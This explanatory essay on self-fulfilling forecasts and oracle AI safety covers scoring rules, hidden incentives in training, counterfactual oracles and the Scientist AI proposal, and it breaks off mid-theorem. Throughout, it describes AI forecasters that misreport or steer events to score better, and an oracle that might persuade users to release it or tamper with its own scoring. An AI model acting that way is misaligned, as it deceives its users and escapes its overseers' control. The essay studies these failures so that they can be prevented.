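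Economists had studied a version of retraining for decades before 2020. In Muth's theory of rational expectations, the economy is at a fixed point from the start. Economists who study adaptive learning try to explain how people could reach that point. In *Learning as a Rational Foundation for Macroeconomics and Finance*, Evans and Honkapohja (2011) suggest assuming that people are about as smart as good economists, who estimate a forecasting model from past data and update it as new data arrive.

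In their simplest example, the price of a good is a constant, plus α times the price people expected, plus the effects of observable conditions and random shocks. Here α corresponds to the slope of g. People estimate the price by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, using all the data so far. They treat the relationship as fixed, although their changing expectations keep shifting it. If α is below 1, this mistake fades away and their expectations converge to rational expectations with probability one, but if α is above 1, they converge with probability zero.

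The test behind this result is expectational stability, or E-stability. Let T be the map from what people believe about the economy to what is true of it when they act on those beliefs. A rational-expectations equilibrium is a fixed point of T. Suppose beliefs φ move continuously towards the truth they produce, at a rate T(φ) − φ. The equilibrium is E-stable if beliefs return to it after a small push. If beliefs consist of a single number, the slope of T at the fixed point must be less than 1. If they consist of several, every eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes there must have a real part below 1, according to the lecture slides *Adaptive Learning*.

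Retraining on the latest data converges only if the slope α is between −1 and 1, whereas E-stability requires only that α be below 1. The difference matters in Muth's example of a market where farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. If they expect a high price they plant more, which lowers the price, so α is negative. Suppose the price is 12 minus twice the expected price, so α is −2 and the fixed point is 4. Farmers who first expect 3 and then always expect last season's price will next expect 6, 0 and 12, with the swings growing each season. Farmers who instead expect the average of all past prices will go from 3 to 6, back to 3 and then to 4, where they stay. Their expectations settle because each new price changes the average less as more seasons are included.

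A long memory is a disadvantage if the economy may change. Evans and Honkapohja describe learners who guard against this by always giving the newest observation the same weight. In the farmers' market, the swings die out only if that weight is less than two thirds. Even then, random shocks keep expectations moving around the fixed point, and in some models of inflation expectations occasionally move far from it for long periods. Learners who leave a relevant variable out of their forecasts may also settle, but only on the best of the rules they are considering. Such a rule is the economists' counterpart of a performatively stable model, which is the best fit available but may still be wrong about individual people.

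*Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (Evans and McGough, 2020) describes E-stability as a way to choose among several equilibria, because people are unlikely to arrive at one that learning leads them away from. For the startup, this test rules out 0.8 but leaves both 0.1 and 0.9 possible.

A policymaker who can change the reaction map has more influence over the result. Evans and McGough cite work by Bullard and Mitra (2002) on the rules central banks use to set interest rates. Even if an economy's only rational-expectations equilibrium is the one the bank is aiming for, people who learn from data may never reach it. The bank has to choose a rule under which mistaken expectations produce outcomes that correct them.

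## Forecasters rewarded for accuracy

Retraining fits a model to the data its predecessor produced, without comparing the data that different models would produce. A person or AI rewarded for accurate forecasts has a reason to make that comparison, and therefore a reason to steer events as well as predict them.

Steering is a problem for oracle AI, a proposal to make advanced AI safer by building systems that only answer questions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that judging an oracle on predictive accuracy gives it an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable. Trying to influence events could do harm even if the forecast doesn't come exactly true.

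### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. Let S(p, q) be the average score for announcing a probability p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q,

so that no forecast does better on average than the truth. It is strictly proper if every false forecast does worse.

The quadratic rule charges the forecaster the squared error, which on average comes to

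(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second is the variance of the event. If the forecast has no effect on q, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, so it does best by honestly announcing q, which reduces that term to zero. The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, scores the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Developers use this rule, under the name cross-entropy loss, to train language models to predict text.

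If the forecast affects the event, q becomes g(p), and the average charge is

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

Now both terms depend on the announcement. An honest forecast still makes the first term zero, but a false one may reduce the variance by more than it adds in inaccuracy. This happens with the startup's investors:

| Announcement | Chance of success that results | Inaccuracy | Variance | Total charge |
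|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

The AI is penalised least for announcing 0 or 1, and each is wrong by five percentage points. The two penalties are equal, so the AI still has no reason to prefer the company's success to its failure.

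On other maps, the forecast with the best expected score leads to the worse outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while the bank's depositors read the forecast. The depositors' reaction map has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An honest forecast of 0.1 leaves the bank fairly safe and has an expected penalty of 0.09 under the quadratic rule. Forecasting that a run is certain has the lowest expected penalty on that map, 0.054, because depositors then withdraw their money and the chance of a run rises to 94.6%.

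### How dishonest the best forecast can be

A different scoring rule might remove the temptation. To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an expert, human or AI, who knows the reaction map and announces the forecast with the highest expected score. The person choosing the scoring rule doesn't know the map.

The analysis rests on a geometric description of proper scoring rules that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007. Let H(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the true probability is q. For a strictly proper rule, the graph of H is a bowl. By announcing p, the expert selects the straight line that touches the bowl at p, and the expected score is the height of that line above the true probability:

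S(p, q) = H(p) + H′(p)(q − p).

Each line touches the bowl at one point and lies below it everywhere else. So if q is fixed, the expert does best by choosing the line that touches the bowl at q, which means telling the truth. But if the announcement moves q, the expert can gain by pushing q up the side of the bowl.

Setting the derivative of S(p, g(p)) to zero shows how the expert balances the two:

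p − g(p) = g′(p) × H′(p)/H″(p).

The left side is the gap between the best forecast and the truth. (If the best forecast is 0 or 1, the right side limits the gap instead of equalling it.) The gap is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event, or if the forecast is at the bottom of the bowl, which is at 0.5 for the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that both cases have probability zero if a smooth reaction map is drawn at random from any of a broad class of distributions. An expert whose best forecast is strictly between 0 and 1 will then almost surely misreport.

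Suppose an event has probability 0.56 + 0.2p when the forecast is p. The only honest forecast is 0.7, which has an expected loss of 0.21 under the quadratic rule. The expected loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.767, where the event's true probability is about 0.713. The forecaster exaggerates by more than five percentage points to reduce the expected loss by about 1%, so a learner that optimises imperfectly might never find the better score.

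The gain from a dishonest forecast can also be large. On the earlier map 0.1 + 0.8p, announcing 0 or 1 instead of the only honest forecast, 0.5, cuts the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.10. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule has a counterexample of this kind. Their proof starts from a world in which every announcement comes true, so every announcement is a fixed point, and picks one of them. Because H is bowl-shaped, some other announcement scores better than the chosen one. They then tilt the map slightly, so that only the chosen fixed point remains. Scores also change only slightly, so the other announcement still scores better even though it is now false. An accuracy-seeking expert therefore won't necessarily report the fixed point, even when there is only one.

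The formula also limits the damage. Let L be the greatest slope of the reaction map, ignoring its sign.

- Under the quadratic rule, H′/H″ is p − 0.5, so the best forecast is at most L/2 from the truth.
- Under the logarithmic rule, H′/H″ never exceeds about 0.22, which makes the limit less than half as large.
- If L is below 1, the best forecast under the quadratic rule is at most L/(2(1 − L)) from the single fixed point.

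If the slope is 0.2, for example, a forecast under the quadratic rule can have an error of up to 10 percentage points and be up to 12.5 points from the honest forecast.

### Two outcomes and three

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the expert as close to honesty as the designer likes, provided the designer knows an upper limit on L. These rules make H curve sharply compared with its slope. If H′(p) = e^(Kp), then H′/H″ is 1/K everywhere, and the best forecast is within L/K of the truth.

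Under such a rule, the penalty for a misreport varies enormously with the true probability. Suppose L is 0.5 and the designer will tolerate an error of one percentage point, so K must be 50. A small misreport then lowers the expert's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI trained under the rule might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with an equally strong guarantee has this defect, and that the range of penalties grows exponentially as the designer asks for more accuracy.

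The rule also gives the expert a preference among fixed points. With H′(p) = e^(Kp), honest forecasts score better the higher they are, so the expert would steer the startup to roughly p = 0.9. That suits the founder if p is the chance of success, but if p were the chance of a bank run, the expert would steer the bank towards one. The designer could reverse the rule to favour low probabilities, but would first need to know which outcome people want.

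With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even near-honesty. For any L, every proper scoring rule allows at least a certain amount of error, and for small L that amount shrinks no faster than L.

The geometry suggests why. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, and the bowl above it has contour lines like those on a map of a valley. A forecaster can misreport by moving its forecast along a contour, and the true probabilities may move uphill in response. To deter that, the bowl has to curve sharply along the contour. It does so only where the contour bends tightly, and contours long enough to cross the triangle can't all bend tightly.

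These results concern a rule that scores a single forecaster. Hudson, a co-author of the paper, later studied rules that score several forecasters jointly.

### How large the errors are in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the best forecasts under the quadratic rule for linear reaction maps. With two outcomes and a slope of 0.5 or less, the largest error reached the theoretical limit, so a slope of 0.2 can produce an error of 10 points. At steeper slopes it fell, because the map became closer to one where every announced forecast comes true.

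For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random maps and obtained results for 948, stopping any calculation that took longer than two minutes. They measured errors as the straight-line distance between the announced and true sets of probabilities. The average error was 0.10, about the same as a forecast that is seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another. The middle half of the errors fell between 0.042 and 0.138. The average distance from the honest forecast was larger, at 0.152. Most errors were far below the theoretical limit, and the position of the fixed point affected them more than the strength of the world's reaction did.

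Errors of five to ten percentage points were therefore common, but random linear maps are weak evidence of how often real audiences react this strongly. The calculations also assume an expert who knows the map perfectly and optimises against it, and a trained AI may do neither.

### What different training methods find

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that reduces its loss fastest. When a forecast affects its own outcome, a developer can calculate that direction in two ways. Under the quadratic rule, the full derivative of the expected loss is

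2(p − g(p)) + g′(p)(1 − 2p).

The second term comes from the forecast's effect on the event. If the developer treats the outcome as a constant, that term disappears and only 2(p − g(p)) remains, which is zero only at a fixed point. Programmers call treating the outcome as a constant a stop-gradient, after the command that excludes part of a formula from differentiation.

The choice between the full gradient and a stop-gradient can change whether the startup is likely to succeed. Suppose an AI first announces a 70% chance of success. Descent along the full gradient raises the forecast to 100% and the company's actual chance to 95%. With a stop-gradient, the forecast falls to 10%, as it does under repeated adjustment. That forecast is honest, but the company will probably fail. From a starting forecast of 30%, the company will probably fail under either method, though the full gradient leads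 to a false forecast of 0% and the stop-gradient to an honest 10%.

Treutlein and Hudson, two members of the 2023 team, worked out which common training methods belong on which side. Ordinary supervised training has a built-in stop-gradient. The model makes a forecast, somebody records the outcome, and the computer treats that outcome as a fixed number when it differentiates the loss. If supervised training or repeated adjustment (also called repeated best response) settles, it settles at a fixed point.

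With small enough steps, stop-gradient training converges on a nearby fixed point if the slope there is below 1, the same condition economists use to test for E-stability. Which fixed point the model reaches depends on the starting forecast and the details of training, not on the score.

Reinforcement learning can push a forecaster towards the forecasts that score best. In a policy-gradient method, the learner tries different forecasts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The method doesn't distinguish points earned through accuracy from points earned by making the event predictable. A learner that records the average score of each possible forecast and announces the one with the highest average has the same tendency.

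Treutlein and Hudson find a similar division in no-regret learning, where developers compare a forecaster's total score with that of its best rival. If developers judge the rivals on the outcomes that the forecaster's own announcements produced, the forecaster can match the best rival only by becoming accurate. But if they judge each rival on the outcomes that its own forecasts would have produced, the forecaster has to find the announcement that scores best, whether or not it is accurate. A prediction market comes close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight, because no single trader can gain much by influencing the event.

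Treutlein and Hudson prefer stop-gradients because people can base decisions on honest forecasts and because the AI doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal of its own. They don't regard the method as safe in general, because training may happen to reach a bad fixed point, and a model may pursue something other than its training objective in new situations. They consider an oracle safest if it forecasts only what it can't influence.

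### Learners that shift their own data

A developer may also remove a stop-gradient by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing the data they receive later. For instance, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but a learner behaves as though it didn't, even with ample capacity and training. They built two small tests to see which training methods keep such incentives hidden.

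In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but reduces the error in the next round by the first number's whole variance. A learner passes if it keeps predicting zero anyway.

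The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The agent's reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to care only about its immediate reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it is giving up reward now for a better situation later, and it fails the test.

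Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost always passed. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. It trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly changing settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. Each learner's objective was unchanged, but learners that happened to improve their own future data scored better, so the outer process copied them.

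Follow-up experiments identified two ways in which this can happen.

- The outer process may judge learners over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised total reward over several steps, cooperation appeared. It did not appear when the outer learner looked at a single step.
- A learner may mistake a correlation for an effect. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with no outer process and no weight on future reward. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees cooperation rewarded with 0 and defection with −½, so the two can look about equally good although defecting always pays more at the time.

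The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve its surroundings then leaves the benefit to another learner, so the outer process no longer favours it. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

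Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Recommenders with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it only when accuracy was above 60%, and below that they caused less, so a test on weak models could miss the problem. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the result shows how training methods respond to such influence, not how much of it real news services have.

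Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, later wrote code to replicate part of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, one of the original researchers suggested trying the experiment on large language models, but gave no experimental results. Text prediction should produce a model that ignores the consequences of its outputs, but the model might still cooperate by imitating people who plan ahead, so the results of explaining the game in a prompt would be hard to interpret. The post instead proposes training the model on the game with immediate rewards only, and treats continued cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But a capable model might recognise the test, particularly if its training data included the 2020 paper.

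### Predict-O-Matic and the perverse donor

In October 2019, Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a general-purpose prediction machine. Demski had in mind a machine that learns by something like gradient descent. The story started a debate about whether such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies, and whether its designers could prevent them by keeping it from modelling itself.

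*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply to the story, argues that the second idea could fail. The machine might notice that some forecaster's predictions always seem to come true, without recognising that forecaster as itself. It could then answer any question well by working out what that forecaster would say and saying it. To do this, it would have to find an answer that remains correct once the forecaster has announced it. Repeated questioning could lead it to such a fixed point even if it had no concept of itself and no wish to influence anyone.

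Other participants accepted that normal training leads to fixed points but questioned why that should be bad. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong answers that a self-confirming prediction need not resemble what would have happened without it. A donor has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and could give up to £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then writes a new cheque for £1 less than the prediction. Only a prediction of £0 can come true. If the donor instead adds £1, up to the maximum, only a prediction of £2 million can. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference, and the result would be the same if the donor added or subtracted a penny instead of £1. If the donor subtracts £1 each time and the charity keeps correcting its forecast, the forecast would fall from £1 million to £0 without ever being wrong by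 more than £1.

This extreme result depends on the cheque rising by £1 for every £1 predicted. Suppose the donor instead gives £500,000 plus half the predicted amount, less £1. The only self-consistent prediction is then £999,998. Without the £1 deduction it would be £1,000,000, so the deduction costs the charity £2. In general, a constant slope of L multiplies a small push by 1/(1 − L), which is 2 at a slope of one half and 100 at a slope of 0.99. At a slope of 1, the effect is limited only by the donor's bank balance.

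Armstrong concedes that few donors behave like this, and that elections and other events that do depend on predictions are usually already close. Armstrong thinks the greater danger is a forecast that suggests a new course of action. The owner of a profitable company asks an AI to predict next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner assumes it has foreseen some disaster and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the AI had predicted ten times the company's present value, the owner might have cancelled every project except the one gamble that could earn that much. Both answers could be self-consistent, and neither is close to the profit the company would have made if the owner hadn't asked.

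One commenter objected that a simple predictor could not discover such answers, because nothing like them appears in its past data. Armstrong replied that it could learn them gradually, because even ordinary forecasts change behaviour a little. The predictor could learn which forecasts are the most self-confirming and build on that experience. Whether it would depends partly on whether its training includes a stop-gradient. Another commenter wanted to ask the AI instead what would happen if it gave no answer.

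## Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

The charity with the perverse donor could ask how much the donor would give if nobody read the prediction. The answer is the £1 million on the original cheque. The answer to a counterfactual question like this doesn't depend on the forecast, so there is no series of corrections down to £0. But an AI scored on what actually happens has no reason to answer the question, because people do read the forecast.

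In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get its users to release it from confinement, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to give such an answer, but also its incentive to give a useful one. To restore the incentive to be useful, they propose a "counterfactual oracle" that receives a score only on rare occasions when its answer stays hidden.

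1. A user asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle writes an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is an erasure event, E, and has a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real value of F and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule S.

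The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Under the quadratic rule, S is −(F − o)², and the expected reward is

−P(E) × [(o − m)² + v],

where m and v are the mean and variance of F when an erasure happens. Neither m nor v depends on o, because nobody sees o in the cases that count, so the oracle cannot gain by steering. The best answer is o = m, the expected outcome given that nobody reads it. For a yes-or-no event, m is the event's probability. In the scored cases the reaction map is flat, so it has exactly one fixed point. An answer that talks people into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because by the time they read it the reward is already 0.

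Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased unread, but not when people read them. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody had read the prediction, the network learned to predict 6. When people read that prediction, the company made 7.8. The self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5.

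### Three ways to leave out the reader

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses the method with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an ordinary oracle, an arrow from the answer to the state of the world represents a means of influencing the world, and an arrow from the state of the world to the reward represents a reason to do so. The method uses a biased coin to select one of two modes, so that the oracle never has both the means and the reason at the same time. In "read mode" the reward is always 0, so the arrow into the reward disappears. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, so the arrow from the answer to the world disappears.

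*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents a version without the coin. Its "twin network" contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The answer affects the first copy, but the reward depends only on how well the answer matches the second. In theory, people could then read every answer, with no erasures. But nobody can observe the second copy, so a developer still needs some way of scoring answers against it. For a concrete training procedure, Everitt and colleagues refer back to the coin.

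Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moves the erasure into the AI's model. The system learns from real observations how the world works, then builds an altered model, the "planning world", in which its users always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events there and displays that answer on the real screen. Every user gets an answer, so the system never observes how people respond to a blank screen and must predict it. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people received an answer to a different question that told them nothing about the present one. For the startup, these might be occasions when investors read a forecast about an unrelated company.

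A developer could also ask the AI to assume that nobody will read its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a purely predictive "Scientist AI", suggests asking for the probability of an event given that the computer immediately deletes the answer. But if that assumption contradicts the AI's training data, the probability is undefined and any number could pass as correct. To limit the danger, a second copy of the AI estimates whether showing people the first copy's answer would do harm, without changing that answer.

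An improbable premise can also mislead a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that people seldom ignore a powerful forecasting system. A model that has to assume they did may infer that something odd has happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, and then predict what that AI would write. People can make the premise more plausible by committing to ignore the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The model then has to assume only that this number came up. Even so, it may assign a higher probability to someone having tampered with the generator than to the number having come up by chance.

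### What real erasures cost

The answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the erased ones, and that scoring still requires the correct answer. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the oracle's answer stays hidden, somebody must try the treatment anyway, or the answer can't be scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the oracle to questions that people can specify completely in advance.

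Erasures must also be frequent enough to train on. If 1% of answers are erased, an oracle needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scores. A bank could ask that many about its borrowers, but a government asking whether a particular war will break out could not. A higher rate produces more data but leaves more people without an answer.

Hospitals face the same trade-off when they update models that predict patients' risks. A high score prompts treatment, the treatment lowers the risk, and a model retrained on those patients underestimates the risk for later patients. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose calculating no score for a random group of patients, giving them ordinary care, and retraining the model on that group alone.

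Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. For a model that hospitals refit every five years, with 400,000 pregnancies between refits, they estimated that the best size for the group left without a score was 10,271, or about 2.6%. A smaller group would make the next model less accurate for everyone else, and a larger one would leave more women without a score. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. The researchers lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with group size, so the figures are only a rough guide. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of patients it learns from, the best group size grows with the square root of the population. A population a quarter as large then needs a group half as large, so twice the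 share of patients go without a score.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a further advantage of choosing the scored cases at random. If the draw comes after the answer and the learner can't predict it, the learner cannot behave well only in the scored cases. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* compares the method with ordinary machine learning. Ordinary supervised training leaves the forecast's influence out of the gradient, but the recorded outcomes still reflect that influence. Erasing the forecast removes it from the outcomes as well.

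The method assumes that the score is sound. In a comment on that post, Alex Turner objected that the score comes from a physical system, which a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with. Training might also produce a model that tries to lower the computed error by any available means. Such a model would behave perfectly in every training case that offered no chance to tamper.

### A second oracle

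When an oracle's answer is hidden, people will be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because the first oracle would then be scored on what happens after people read the second one's answer. Its best answer would be E[F | E₁], the expected outcome given that its own answer is hidden, but the user wants E[F | E₁, E₂], the expected outcome given that both answers are hidden.

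Suppose the answer from the founder's first oracle is erased, but the investors read a second oracle's answer of 0.40. The company's chance falls to about 0.31, so the first oracle learns that 0.31 was the right answer. If the second oracle learns from occasions when people read the first one's answer, it will move to about 0.23. The two oracles' answers will keep falling until they reach 0.1, just as a single forecaster's do when it keeps correcting itself.

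This can happen even if nobody deliberately consults a second oracle. Another comment on the same post imagines several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market and hide its answers at different times. Each oracle learns from days when the others' forecasts moved prices. The groups could avoid this by using the same random draw to decide when to hide answers, but competing traders may not want to coordinate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that another AI might work out what the hidden answer would have been and tell people. It tentatively suggests asking about a world with no powerful AI systems, but that premise becomes harder to reconcile with the evidence as such systems spread.

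### When the premise is false

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question itself. A user who asks it intends to read the answer, so she already knows that the premise that nobody will read it is false. If the outcome depends on what she believes, the answer describes a situation she won't be in. The founder is told that her chance is 0.40, but it is about 0.31 once her investors have read that number. An erasure rule stops the oracle from benefiting from its influence, but the answers people read still influence them as much as any other forecast would.

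The size of the error depends on how people react:

| Question | Answer if nobody reads it | Result once people read that answer | Self-consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the startup succeed? | 40% | about 31% | 10%, 80%, 90% |
| How much profit will the fictional company make? | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| How much will the donor who subtracts £1 give? | £1,000,000 | £999,999 | £0 |
| Will there be a famine? | 100% | 0% | none |

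For the charity, an error of £1 is acceptable if it avoids a prediction of £0. The founder's error of nine percentage points is more serious. Heitzig's map fixes how investors react to the number 0.40. Real investors might react differently if they understood that the number described a company about which they had read no forecast, but their reaction would not necessarily bring the chance back to 0.40.

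In the famine case, no grain arrives without a forecast and famine is certain, so the oracle answers 100%. The government reads the answer and sends grain, and nobody starves. The forecast turns out to be completely wrong, but it is the one the government needs. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks want "self-negating prophecies". But scoring this forecast with a real erasure would mean letting a famine happen, so the government would do better to use Holtman's planning world, provided the system can learn from famines that struck before anyone issued forecasts.

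Doctors also need to know what will happen if they do nothing. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A self-consistent score might be 30%, which prompts a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The score is accurate, but it doesn't show how much the patient would gain from stronger treatment. Heitzig's objection is weak here, because the doctor asks what would happen without treatment to decide whether to treat the patient, which would make the premise false.

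A self-consistent answer is more useful to someone who has to adapt to what happens once everyone has read the forecast. Suppose a traffic service predicts how busy each road would be if no driver saw the prediction. It reports a jam on the main road and a clear side road, so its users all turn onto the side road, which then jams. A driver choosing a route needs a forecast that allows for how other drivers will respond to it.

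For some questions, the best answer is the same whether or not anyone reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call these questions "top answer preserving". For example, if someone asks which share on a list will rise most next week, naming the share that would have come first anyway will probably just increase its lead.

The founder may need both kinds of answer. To decide whether to publish a forecast, she should compare her 40% chance without one to the chance she would have after each possible announcement. If she publishes one, it needs to still be true after her investors have read it, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all meet that condition. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of choosing among them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on consequence-invariant training, which never uses the effects of the AI's answers as a signal for changing the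 AI.

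## Training without a stake in the outcome, and fixed rules for choosing among answers

Counterfactual oracles leave some users without an answer, and the answers people do read may stop being true once they act on them. Three more recent designs let people read every answer and react to it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues train a predictor that gains nothing from people's reactions. Heitzig uses a fixed rule to determine the set of probabilities that the AI reports. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, makes predictors compete so that none of them gains by steering the outcome.

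### A predictor trained on a fixed record

In the Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a developer assembles a dataset and freezes it before training starts. The predictor, Q, then learns to approximate the posterior, Pₙ. Pₙ is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad range of theories about the world and updating on the whole dataset by Bayes' rule. The training loss is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question.

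Most text enters the dataset as a record of who said what. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards is recorded as the fact that the society made this claim in 2025. The predictor has to estimate separately how likely the claim is to be true. When people write about their goals, the predictor should likewise treat the text as evidence about those people, not as a pattern to imitate.

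Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the loss, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on what happens when people use the predictor's answers. For instance, a developer could not release five versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this kind of selection favoured learners that changed their own input data. The developer may record what happened after each forecast, but may use that record only as data for a later training run.

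The formal definition uses rearrangements of possible futures. Let σ be a rearrangement that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities that the ideal reasoner started with. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such σ and every question about y given x. Its answers would then be the same if someone swapped the labels on equally likely futures. A training process is consequence-invariant if swapping the labels never changes the probability of an update.

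Suppose a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and announcing any chance of an upward move between 25% and 75% makes that the true chance. A predictor could steer the counter towards 10 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be correct. But up and down are interchangeable here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75% at 5 must announce 25% at −5, which means it cannot steer the counter towards 10 from both places. It could still steer the counter towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

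Bengio and colleagues prove that Pₙ is consequence-invariant. They also require the training process to be consequence-invariant, but not every intermediate predictor, because a partly trained predictor makes asymmetric errors and will almost certainly not be invariant.

### One training target, several possible announcements

A low forecast can precede failure because the forecaster saw signs of trouble or because the forecast scared investors away. To isolate the effect of the forecast, the predictor treats each announcement as an intervention, as if something outside the model had set the number regardless of the evidence. In the startup example, it would predict a 31% chance of success after an announcement of 40%, and a 10% chance after an announcement of 10%. In effect, it learns the reaction map g. The map has three fixed points, but g(p) has only one value for each p, so the training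 target is unique.

The fixed-point problem returns when somebody has to decide what to announce. A separate program, the scaffold, looks for a number q such that

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

where "do" marks an intervention. If there are several solutions, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of some harm. A developer who counted the company's failure as the harm would have the scaffold announce 0.9 to the founder. One who worried about investors losing their money might prefer 0.1, because a gloomy forecast attracts less of it. The design makes this choice visible, but people still have to make it.

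The scaffold also has a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. It measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as about 0.7. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

### The safety bound

A predictor that underestimated harm could get dangerous answers past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. They measure the increase by the ideal posterior Pₙ. Their theorem states that, at every training step t,

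νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

- νₜ(dangerous) is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step t.
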